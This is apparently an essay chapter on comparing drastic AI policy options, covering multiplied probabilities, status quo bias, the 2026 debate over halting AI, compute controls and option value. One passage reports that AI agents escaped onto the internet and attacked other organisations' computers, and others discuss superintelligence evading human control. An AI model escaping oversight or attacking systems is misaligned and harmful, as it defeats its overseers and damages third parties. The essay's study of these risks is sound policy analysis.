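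A forecast about AI shows how much can depend on this. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that would have to happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They assigned each a probability, from 16% to 95%, and multiplied these to get 0.4%. They conceded that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their estimates allowed for earlier steps and for other routes. But halving their estimated chance of failure at every step would raise the result to 12%, thirty times as high.

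Respectable people use the method. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work "absolutely ridiculous". Kaufman replied that his figures did assume success at the earlier stages, and that he had wanted the answer to be higher. A participant in a forecasting project recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

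Listing many ways an option could fail can make failure seem too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each item in a long list makes the total far too high. For example, an author might list ten different ways regulation could fail and give each 5%, for a total of 50%, when each deserves 2%, for a total of 20%. So an author who itemises the ways regulation could fail but describes surveillance in a single paragraph gives surveillance an advantage, even if every item is plausible.

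The remedy is to estimate every option both step by step and as a whole. If the first method gives a plan 35% and the second gives it 60%, someone should check whether the people who judged it as a whole overlooked a step, or whether the person who listed the steps overlooked a connection between them.

### Options that sound extreme and the default that nobody tests

People also reject drastic options without testing them, as MIRI's leaders did for years with an international halt. If a measure sounds extreme, that is some evidence against it, because measures that concentrate a lot of power have often gone badly. Anyone who relies on this evidence should say how strong it is and still examine the proposal as closely as any other.

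The default option of carrying on as before most often escapes scrutiny. It seems tested because people are already living with it. With AI, that experience is only a partial test, because the same policy has different effects as the systems become more capable. Leaving companies alone with next year's models is untried too. Barnett and Scher do assess the dangers of the default, as one of their four scenarios.

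People seem to favour whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable service.

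Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity and also bad to reduce it, she should explain why the present level is the best. For most quantities, there are only a few levels at which a small change in either direction makes things worse, and it would be a coincidence if today's level were one of them. For example, an official who opposes both a modest increase and a modest cut in government inspection of AI companies should give a reason to think that the current amount, which is largely an accident of past budgets and laws, is about right.

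Someone who prefers the status quo may have a reason to. Bostrom and Ord allow that the cost of changing can outweigh the benefit, and for this reason they doubt whether the United States should adopt the metric system. A change may also risk a large loss for a small gain.

They designed a second version, the double reversal test, to account for such costs. In their example, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a safe therapy would make up for the loss. Most people would take the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone a little cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, which suggests that the therapy would have been worth having even without the poison. The same test can be applied to AI inspection. Suppose companies move some of their data centres abroad, and lawmakers give inspectors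 stronger powers to compensate. If the official would keep those powers after the data centres return, she should ask why she opposed them before.

The reversal test is of little use for judging the most drastic options. It needs a quantity that can go up or down, and the choice of whether to have a world government is hard to put in that form. Bostrom and Ord add in a note that the test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best level. For example, someone could easily think the world needs a little more surveillance and still reject cameras in every home. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors believed, and that they missed one way of justifying the present level.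 The test can also only raise a suspicion of bias, not show that a change would be good.

### One template for every option

A more general safeguard is to make everyone answer the same questions about every option, including the default. The default needs its own description, such as what AI companies and governments will probably do over the next five years if nobody adopts a new policy. A workable template could be quite short:

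| Question | Rule for every option |
|---|---|
| Who would act, with what means and by when? | Give the same amount of detail |
| What are the steps? | Estimate each one assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, and list other routes |
| How likely is success overall? | Add a guess from someone who has not seen the steps |
| How would people behave? | Assume ordinary officials and companies, and opponents who respond |
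| What harm would it do? | Count the harm if it works and the harm if it fails |
| How hard did anyone look for objections? | Record the hours and who spent them |

At least one supporter and one opponent of each option should fill in the template separately. The most useful result is often learning exactly where they disagree. Suppose a supporter of a licensing law gives it a 40% chance of working and an opponent gives it 10%. When they compare templates, they find that they disagree only about whether courts would uphold the law. The supporter puts the chance at 80% and the opponent at 20%. They can then ask constitutional lawyers about that step instead of arguing about whether licensing works.

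Yang's experiments give some indirect support for fixing the questions beforehand. In the original task, one agent, GLM-5.2, concluded that alcohol caused the cancer in every run but blamed the vaccine in only 12%, a gap of 88 percentage points. When Yang specified exactly which effect to estimate, the gap fell to 72 points. When Yang also pointed out that two of the variables came after the exposure, it fell to 54, still more than half of the original gap.

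Someone who asks an AI to fill in all the templates may therefore get a table that reflects the AI's prior beliefs. This varies by model. GPT-5.6 Sol often applied a fixed rule regardless of the results, and its yes-or-no answers in the medical task did not change with the description. A reviewer could test a model similarly by giving it the same evidence under the names of two different policies.

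### When unequal scrutiny is fair

It can be reasonable to check surprising evidence more carefully. Suppose a planner is 90% sure that an inspection scheme would fail, and she can buy independent expert reports that are right 80% of the time. If the first report agrees with her, her confidence rises to 97%. A second report that disagreed would only bring her back to 90%, so it could not change her plan and is not worth buying. If the first report disagrees, her confidence falls to 69%, and a second contrary report would lower it to 36%. That could change her plan, so the second report may be worth buying.

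*Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) develops this idea into a mathematical model, in which a rational person with limited attention generally values further information more after evidence that contradicts her beliefs, though an outsider might call her biased. The same reasoning may excuse some of the people with the saliva strips, since most people have good reason to think they do not have a rare disease. But the planner never checked the report that agreed with her, so she should not later count it as though she had.

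It is also fair to set a higher bar for a measure that people could never undo, but that caution should affect the decision about whether to act, not the estimate of whether the measure would work. People do not always keep the two separate. In *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning*, Cusimano found that people ask for less evidence for beliefs that would do good than for beliefs that might do harm, and sometimes recommend poorly supported beliefs because of the good they would do. Suppose a critic thinks a surveillance system has a 40% chance of preventing an attack but writes down 20% because the system frightens her. If she then counts the danger of tyranny against the system, she has counted that danger twice. A supporter who raises the figure to 60% because the attack would be terrible makes the same mistake.

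Reviewers also have limited time and should spend most of it where it could change the decision. A plan that a government is about to adopt therefore needs more thorough study than a hopeless one. In an argument by elimination, the plan about to be adopted is the last one left, so it should get more scrutiny than the options already rejected.

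## The arguments for and against a halt to AI development

People debated a halt more than any other drastic option in 2026, and both sides argue by elimination. Supporters say that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will kill everyone no matter who builds it, so governments must stop everyone from building it. Opponents say that no government can stop everyone, so the most responsible developers must build it first.

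### The case for a halt

The best-known case for a halt is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers do not write an AI's goals but train it until it performs well, and that it ends up with goals nobody chose. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would have no use for people, people could not defeat it, and nobody would get a second attempt at aligning one. If this is right, a careful company, a democratic government and an international laboratory would all fail for the same reason, so Yudkowsky and Soares can rule out every proposal for who should build superintelligence without answering each one separately. They also reject the companies' hope that AI systems will work out how to align their successors, because they think an AI clever enough to do that is already too dangerous to trust.

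Some advocates of a halt want an international authority to monitor advanced chips and to let nobody keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unsupervised. Governments would also ban research into more efficient AI methods. As a precedent for such an effort, they offer the Second World War, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. This shows how much frightened governments can do, but the Allies were fighting an enemy, whereas a halt would require governments to give up something that many of them want.

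Barnett and Scher, whose four scenarios appeared at the start, give separate grounds for rejecting each rival to a halt:

| Rival | Main grounds for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Light regulation | Nobody has explained how it would stay stable. Companies would release models that help terrorists make biological weapons, which are easier to use than to defend against. |
| A US national project | The United States would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, protect its secrets, keep control of the AI, turn its advantage into lasting control and prevent a power grab at home. |
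| Mutual threats of sabotage | Each state would need to see its rivals' projects and be able to damage them. A secret or very fast project could escape, and an attack could start a war. |

These are mostly claims that an option probably won't work. The national project looks bad partly because Barnett and Scher list so many things that have to go right. A halt also depends on several steps: the United States and China must agree, inspectors must find hidden data centres, research must not make it possible to build dangerous AI on small computers, the agreement must survive changes of leader, and somebody must eventually learn to build AI safely. If each step had a 70% chance of success, given success at the earlier ones, the national project's six steps would have a 12% chance of all succeeding and the halt's five would have a 17% chance. That difference is much smaller than a reader would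 expect from the phrase "unacceptable risk".

Barnett and Scher have a good reason to prefer the halt even if it is about as likely to fail as the national project. A treaty that collapses after three years has probably still gained the world some time, whereas everyone may die if the national project loses control of its AI. The comparison would change if enforcing the treaty led to a nuclear war.

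Other campaigners, including the computer scientist David Krueger and Andrea Miotti, who runs the group ControlAI, want to stop the race to superintelligence. Miotti has proposed a twenty-year prohibition. Barnett and Scher say a halt should instead last until researchers are justifiably confident that they can proceed safely, which could take decades.

### The case for building first

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a clear version of the opposite argument in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The method for building powerful AI is so simple, he wrote, that if one company stopped, others would build it almost as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would convince them otherwise. He allowed for a slight moderation of the pace if controls on chip exports kept those countries behind.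 Set out as an elimination, the argument is:

One argument against a halt starts from three possible outcomes: everyone stops developing advanced AI, a rival builds it first, or we build it first. Its premises are that nobody can make everyone stop and that a rival must not build it first. Its conclusion is that we should build it first.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this reasoning took hold among US officials after the release of ChatGPT. They came to believe that human-level AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently.

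*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* identifies premises that the argument leaves unstated. One is that AI could give a state a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Without that premise, the United States could recover from coming second to China, and avoiding that loss would not justify a large risk of extinction.

The argument also assumes that the rival is racing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then, it accepts somewhat weaker models and concentrates on using AI in its economy. If this is accurate, the leading American companies are mostly racing one another, and American law could slow them all down.

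China's progress may partly depend on America's. Anthropic, which favours keeping the American lead, says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too little computing power, and have stayed close partly through loopholes in US export controls. *America First* says that the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew on American models, so slowing the American companies would probably slow openly released models elsewhere. But the same essay puts Chinese models only months behind. Even if Chinese laboratories rely partly on American work, they could still overtake American companies that stopped for several years.

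Finally, the argument assumes that the winner could control what it had built. Carlsmith has a simple model of a race between two countries that shows how much depends on this. If your country builds superintelligence and the other does not, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. Now add some invented values: 100 for a surviving world that your country leads, 50 for one that the rival leads, 75 for one that they shape together, and 0 for extinction. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. Your country's expected values are then:

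| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
| **You rush** | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | ½ × 50 + ½ × 20 = 35 |

Each country does better to rush if its rival rushes and to hold back if its rival holds back, which game theorists call a stag hunt. This is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. On these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 46% chance that its rival will too. Carlsmith warns that a country can cause the race it predicts by announcing that its rival is bound to cheat.

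The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma for someone who thinks a world led by the rival would be worth nothing. If that person values the shared world at 50, holding back together gives 45, less than the 50 from rushing alone. A government that does not believe in the danger of extinction will also rush no matter what its rival does, and has no reason to want an agreement.

Carlsmith more harshly criticizes opponents who admit that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only if it restrains AI development. For those scenarios, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die." Carlsmith writes only for himself, but he works at Anthropic, whose chief executive opposes a halt.

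The charge is fair against anyone who dismisses restraint as unrealistic without further argument. An opponent can reply that restraint would fail in those scenarios anyway, or that preparing for them would make other scenarios worse. Carlsmith acknowledges this trade-off in a note. But opponents then have to estimate it, and the estimate could easily favour spending at least some effort on restraint.

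People who want a halt face a version of the same charge. In *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander criticises the view that responsible companies should stop on their own and raise awareness. He supports working for a global pause, but objects that people who hold this view have no plan for surviving if everyone else keeps racing.

### Options that the two arguments leave out

The choice between "everyone stops" and "somebody builds it" leaves out every option that depends on timing or on what other countries do. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace made the related complaint that people worried about AI were dismissing a wide range of ways to slow it down before thinking much about any of them.

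One such option is a conditional pause, which the forecaster Eli Lifland proposes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would gain time and show China that it was serious. The two governments would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

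This plan answers the objection that rivals will continue, because it includes a response if they do. Its main risk is that the United States would use up its lead during the talks. If the lead is nine months and the talks take six, American developers would have three months left in which to be careful. An opponent could also object that China would do better to prolong the talks than to sign or refuse.

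Alexander describes another option, "burning the lead", for a world where a global pause isn't possible. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would stop together just before superintelligence and use whatever lead they had, perhaps two months or six, to do safety research with their most advanced AI. He calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan. He thinks people should work for a global pause and keep this plan as a backup, and he objects to giving it up for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

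Carlsmith prefers restraint at every stage of development to a single pause. Developers would have to show that each new level of capability was safe before they moved to it, and the required standard could change if unapproved projects were catching up. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody knows how to show this, and that a mistaken approval at the last stage would be fatal. This is a strong objection to approving superintelligence soon, but not to having the approval system, because regulators could always refuse approval.

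People who disagree about whether to halt AI development could still agree to prepare the ability to halt it. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and it closely resembles Barnett and Scher's Off Switch. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic lists some of the technical work involved, such as measuring how fast AI is progressing, how much AI research is automated, and what companies use their computing power for. A country that fears being overtaken also needs these measurements, because they would show whether a rival was keeping an agreement.

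Most of these options can fit within the halt argument as routes to a halt. They are a bigger problem for the argument for building first, whose second premise is that nobody can make everyone stop. Even if that is true, it is no reason to skip the offer to China, or to reach superintelligence six months earlier than competition requires.

### Why computers are easier to control than ideas

Advanced AI depends on equipment that governments can find. Carlsmith notes that the most advanced chips depend on very few companies at critical points in the supply chain, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, and TSMC, which makes the chips. Training the largest models also takes huge data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could visit these centres, and the chips could help report their location and what they were connected to. Countries could also agree to build data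 centres where other countries could easily destroy them if the agreement broke down.

Better algorithms reduce how much of this equipment a developer needs, and a small team can work on them in secret. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about 27 months, because about 3.3 halvings cut the computing power needed to a tenth. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years.

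The halving time could plausibly be anything from 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the computing power might need anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years. A halt would probably slow research on better algorithms, since researchers need computers for their experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. A treaty could lower its limit on computing power over time, but at the estimated rate the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years just to offset better algorithms.

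This explains why Yudkowsky and Soares want such a low limit on chips and a ban on research. Carlsmith thinks one government could enforce a research ban fairly well within its own borders, but that enforcing one between governments that distrust each other would be very hard. He also thinks the monitoring needed for high confidence in compliance would bring many of the dangers of global surveillance. He concludes that a large coalition could probably control computing power well enough to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer, though he is much less hopeful about decades.

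#### Restarting safely

Within one country, a regulator could approve the resumption of development much as regulators approve aircraft. A company would submit evidence of safety, and officials would check it without passing its secrets to competitors. But nobody is neutral enough to do this between countries. If an American company had to show its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would assume that China would soon have them. Any secret projects would also benefit from those methods, so a halt could not last as long.

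Governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but whichever country was ahead would have to give up its lead in algorithms. They could also halt all development and leave the question of restarting for later, which some campaigners prefer because it is simple. Carlsmith accepts that a simple halt might be worthwhile if further progress were extremely dangerous, but he thinks governments are less likely to join one with no serious plan for ending it. He also suspects that imperfect enforcement would soon make the question of restarting urgent. AI-assisted checking might let inspectors confirm that a system was safe without learning how it worked, though nobody has shown how to do this for a superintelligence.

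#### Power and authoritarian states

An aviation authority can ground aircraft without owning any, but in an international halt to AI development, it is harder to separate the power to stop AI from the power to use it. Countries could enforce a halt by all working through a single joint project, or one country could gain overwhelming military superiority, perhaps by using AI, and impose a halt on the rest. In either case, the people who decide when development may resume could also control the most powerful systems. This is Carlsmith's main worry about restraint, and he is much less concerned about ordinary domestic regulation or a company dropping out of the race.

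Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states, which might not regulate themselves when democracies did, or might use an international halt to catch up. A halt that stopped everyone's progress would avoid this in principle, but freezing algorithms is the hardest part to enforce. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. But unrestrained development can also concentrate power, in a company or in the government that wins the race, and a halt would give people time to strengthen the checks on both.

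### The September 2026 calls for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet and attacked other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Charles Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

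In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

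He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Studying them was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He proposed a slowdown rather than a halt, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

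Rivals agreed within hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds advanced models, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *AI"踩不踩刹车"，怎么都得扯上中国*, 2026). The title of Guancha's article is a complaint that Americans bring up China whether or not they want to slow AI down.

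#### Objections from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that whoever won AI would win. According to Aldo Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026), he also called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought their models were dangerous, they were free to slow down by themselves. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

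Sacks had a point about the companies' own choices. OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. But a company that believes in the danger may still be reluctant to slow down alone, because the others would be free to continue.

On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China wanted AI to develop for good and firmly opposed attacks that distorted the facts. Reporters set her statement beside these events, but she was not answering his proposal. 观察者网 did criticise it, pointing out that Amodei wanted any slowdown, at least in the near term, to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, with tighter limits on chips for China. This is a weakness in the plan, because China has less reason to join an agreement that its rivals have designed to keep it behind,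 and in the two-country game each side's restraint depends on expecting the other to hold back.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and compared this to Cold War treaties that limited missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

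#### What the companies did next

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House had reached a voluntary accord with leading companies which, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps across the industry. It had also moved towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reported that he thought a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted it would last.

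These events refute the claim that competing AI companies would never publicly support a slowdown. But none of the companies had accepted a binding limit on its own speed that an outsider could enforce. Letting in evaluators is a real concession and would make a later agreement easier to check, but it does not limit how fast a company can develop AI.

Endorsing a slowdown does not bind a company to slow down, so an endorsement should change the forecast only moderately. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that the companies would accept binding limits. Suppose also that the companies would endorse Amodei's essay with 90% probability if they were willing to accept such limits, and with 40% probability if they were not. After the endorsements, the estimate should rise to 20%. A signed contract with penalties should raise it much more, because a company that meant to keep racing would be unlikely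 to sign one.

### What a halt would cost

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long halt would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Advanced AI might also protect civilisation from other disasters, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential disaster of this kind at roughly 0.1% a year.

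Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that considers only the interests of people alive today and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives. For them, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than their risk of dying that year. This is true even if the danger starts at 99%, because the comparison depends on how fast the danger falls. Bostrom concludes that a delay of a few years at most would usually serve them best.

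The best length of delay depends heavily on the figures used. Suppose building superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. With Carlsmith's 0.75% annual risk of death, people should wait about ten years. Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left, which gives an annual risk of 2.5%, and at that rate even one year of delay would slightly lower a person's chance of survival. If the only aim is humanity's long-term survival, the relevant annual figure is 0.1%, and the best wait is nearly thirty years.

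Carlsmith thinks that Bostrom's figure is too high and that leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission. He expects the benefits of at least a few years of delay to outweigh the harms. But he criticises campaigners who would keep a halt in place until there was something like a formal proof of safety, however slowly the risk was falling. If research stops making progress, each further year of a halt adds other dangers without any benefit.

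#### Whether a pause would become permanent

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (30 November 2026), wolajacy argues that a pause now would probably mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Rapid progress depends on enormous investment, and investors are easily frightened. If funding stopped during a pause, it would be hard to restore, and AI would progress only as fast as chips improved. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone alive would eventually die.

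Three weeks earlier, Grace took the opposite view in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks there is little risk that a halt would last an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who does not want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it.

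Grace's position seems stronger on whether a pause would last for ever. Investors have returned to AI after earlier slumps, and by wolajacy's own account chips would keep improving during a pause, which would make a restart cheaper every year. A very long pause is more plausible than a permanent one. Bans on human cloning have lasted for decades with little sign of ending. But cloning people would never have been nearly as profitable as AI, so governments faced much less pressure to allow it.

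Even a small chance that a pause would become permanent could matter if the loss were large enough. Suppose building now has an 80% chance of reaching a future worth 100, and a successful pause would raise this to 90%. If a future without superintelligence were worth nothing, as wolajacy comes close to saying, the pause would be a mistake once it had more than an 11% chance of becoming permanent. But most people would presumably put some value on centuries of ordinary human life. If such a future were worth 60, the pause would be the better choice up to a 33% chance of becoming permanent.

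Some opponents say both that a halt could not be enforced and that it might never end. These objections are consistent if weak enforcement would fail and enforcement strong enough to work would need a global authority that might never give up its power. But opponents can't count the full harm of both outcomes against the same treaty, because a halt that is widely violated after four years will not also prevent superintelligence forever.

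### The time needed and the time available

Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, how many months or years ahead the leading country is, and how long an international agreement could hold.

If the necessary safety work takes less time than the leading country's lead, that country can slow down by itself and still finish first. Amodei's position is close to this, since he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk and that export controls can preserve the American lead. But if Chinese models are only months behind, the lead is already too short unless those controls lengthen it.

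If making AI safe takes longer than the American lead will last, but less time than an agreement could hold, an international pause is the best option. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, so he wants a deal with China. His plan would work if, for example, the slowdown had to last five years and an agreement could hold for six.

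If making AI safe takes longer than any agreement could hold, a halt will end before the work is done. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal may have this problem, because they want to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains, because scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. He doubts that a halt could last that long. Supporters of a long halt therefore need to show how it would survive better algorithms and changes of government. If they cannot, they could still defend a shorter halt for whatever safety it gained.

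Researchers can estimate the lead by testing Chinese and American models, and they may learn how fast alignment is improving from the systems that companies already have. The only way to find out whether China would accept a verifiable agreement is to offer one, and there may not be much time to do that. Jurkovic thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 without a slowdown. He argues that in many of the scenarios where companies fail to solve alignment along the way, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months of November 2026.

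## From the last remaining option to a decision to act

Even if a proponent has fairly shown that every option on a good list is weak except one drastic option, she still has to show that this option would do more good than harm, that it cannot wait, and that whoever would carry it out is entitled to do so. If she expects superintelligence as soon as Jurkovic does, she will be tempted to skip these steps.

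### How much there is to lose

A drastic option can make matters worse, and how much weight that risk deserves depends on what would happen without the option. Suppose an option has a 15% chance of working, and success would raise humanity's chance of survival to 90%. If it backfires, say by starting a war, the chance of survival falls to 5%. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Someone who thinks humanity has a 20% chance without the option should accept it as long as the chance of a backfire is below 70%, because success would add 70 points and a backfire would take away only 15. Someone who puts that chance at 60% should refuse if the chance of a backfire is above about 8%, because success would add 30 points and a backfire would take away 55.

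Two people can therefore agree about everything the option would do and still disagree about whether to use it. A proponent who misjudges the chance of survival without the option can also mistake a loss for a gain. If she believes that chance is 20% when it is really 60%, and the option has a 40% chance of backfiring, she expects the option to add 4.5 percentage points, but on average it takes away 17.5. Almost any gamble looks good if doom is nearly certain, so that premise needs the most careful checking. These figures also cover only survival, so they leave out the years that anyone killed in a failed attempt would lose, even if the disaster came later anyway.

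### The rule for waiting

The comparative rule from the start treats "keep looking" as one of the options. For a proponent who already has a usable plan, this means she should keep searching while

> chance of finding a better option in time × gain from it > expected loss from delay

Suppose her drastic option offers a 15% chance of survival, and a year of searching has a one-in-ten chance of finding a plan that offers 40%. But by then it may be too late for any plan to work.

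| | Distant deadline | Near deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is too late within a year | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of finding a better plan in time | 9.8% | 7% |
| That chance × 25 points | 2.45 points | 1.75 points |
| Expected loss from delay | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Chance of survival if she waits a year | 17.2% | 12.3% |

She should wait in the first case and act in the second. Waiting and acting are equally good when the chance of being too late is one in seven. If she thinks the two deadlines are equally likely, she puts that chance at 16%, slightly above one in seven, so a better forecast of the deadline might help her more than another idea for a plan.

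The answer can change as the search goes on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a better plan exists and, if one does, each year of searching has a 20% chance of finding it. The first year then has a 10% chance of success. After five failed years, the sixth has only about a 5% chance, because the failures are evidence that no better plan exists. At that point, she should act if the chance of being too late is above about 8% a year.

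Looking only one year ahead can also make people give up too soon. Suppose inspectors need two years to develop a way of detecting hidden data centres, and the work has a 60% chance of producing the 40% plan. If each year of waiting carries a 10% chance of being too late, waiting one year lowers the chance of survival from 15% to 13.5%, but waiting two raises it to 24.3%. So the proponent should act only when no length of wait passes the test.

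#### Irreversible choices

Waiting is worth more when nobody can undo the action. Suppose governments are considering a world authority that they could never dissolve. It has a 60% chance of making the world better by 100 units and a 40% chance of making it worse by 100, so its expected value is 20. In a year they will know which outcome to expect. If they wait, they can create it only if it would help, for an expected value of 60. Waiting is therefore worth 40 units more than acting at once. Economists call this difference option value, the value of keeping a choice open because better information or options may arrive.

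If they could instead dissolve the authority after a year, losing 10 units of value but preventing any harm, acting at once would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56. Waiting would be worth 60, only 4 more. If a year's delay lost 10 units, they should act at once if they could undo the choice, and otherwise wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about building on wild land, which developers can put off for a year but cannot reverse.

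The advice reverses if the opportunity to act is likely to disappear soon. If there is an 80% chance that rivals will make the authority impossible by next year, waiting has an expected value of only 0.2 × 60 = 12, compared with 20 for acting now. Waiting is also pointless if nobody will learn anything in the meantime.

The prospect of losing an option is a reason to hurry only if the option is worth taking. Those who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb were right that they would soon lose the chance, but that did not make the war worth starting.

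Doing nothing about AI can also be irreversible, because it could lead to extinction. A government therefore can't use the rule "avoid what cannot be undone" to choose between accepting a permanent world authority and risking an unsafe superintelligence. The rule does favour measures that postpone both, such as a temporary pause or the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose. These would also give people more time to look for other options.

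### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, use the release of rabbits in Australia to illustrate what happens when any one of several people can act for everyone. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits there, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

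In their model, each agent wants to act only if it would serve the common good. Each one's estimate of the value of acting is the true value plus a random error. If an action is harmful and each of N agents has a chance p of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

> 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. The problem arises because the most optimistic agent's estimate determines whether anyone acts, and with more agents that estimate tends to be further from the truth.

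The 65% figure assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same argument, the chance would be 10%. The true figure for a pivotal act is probably between the two.

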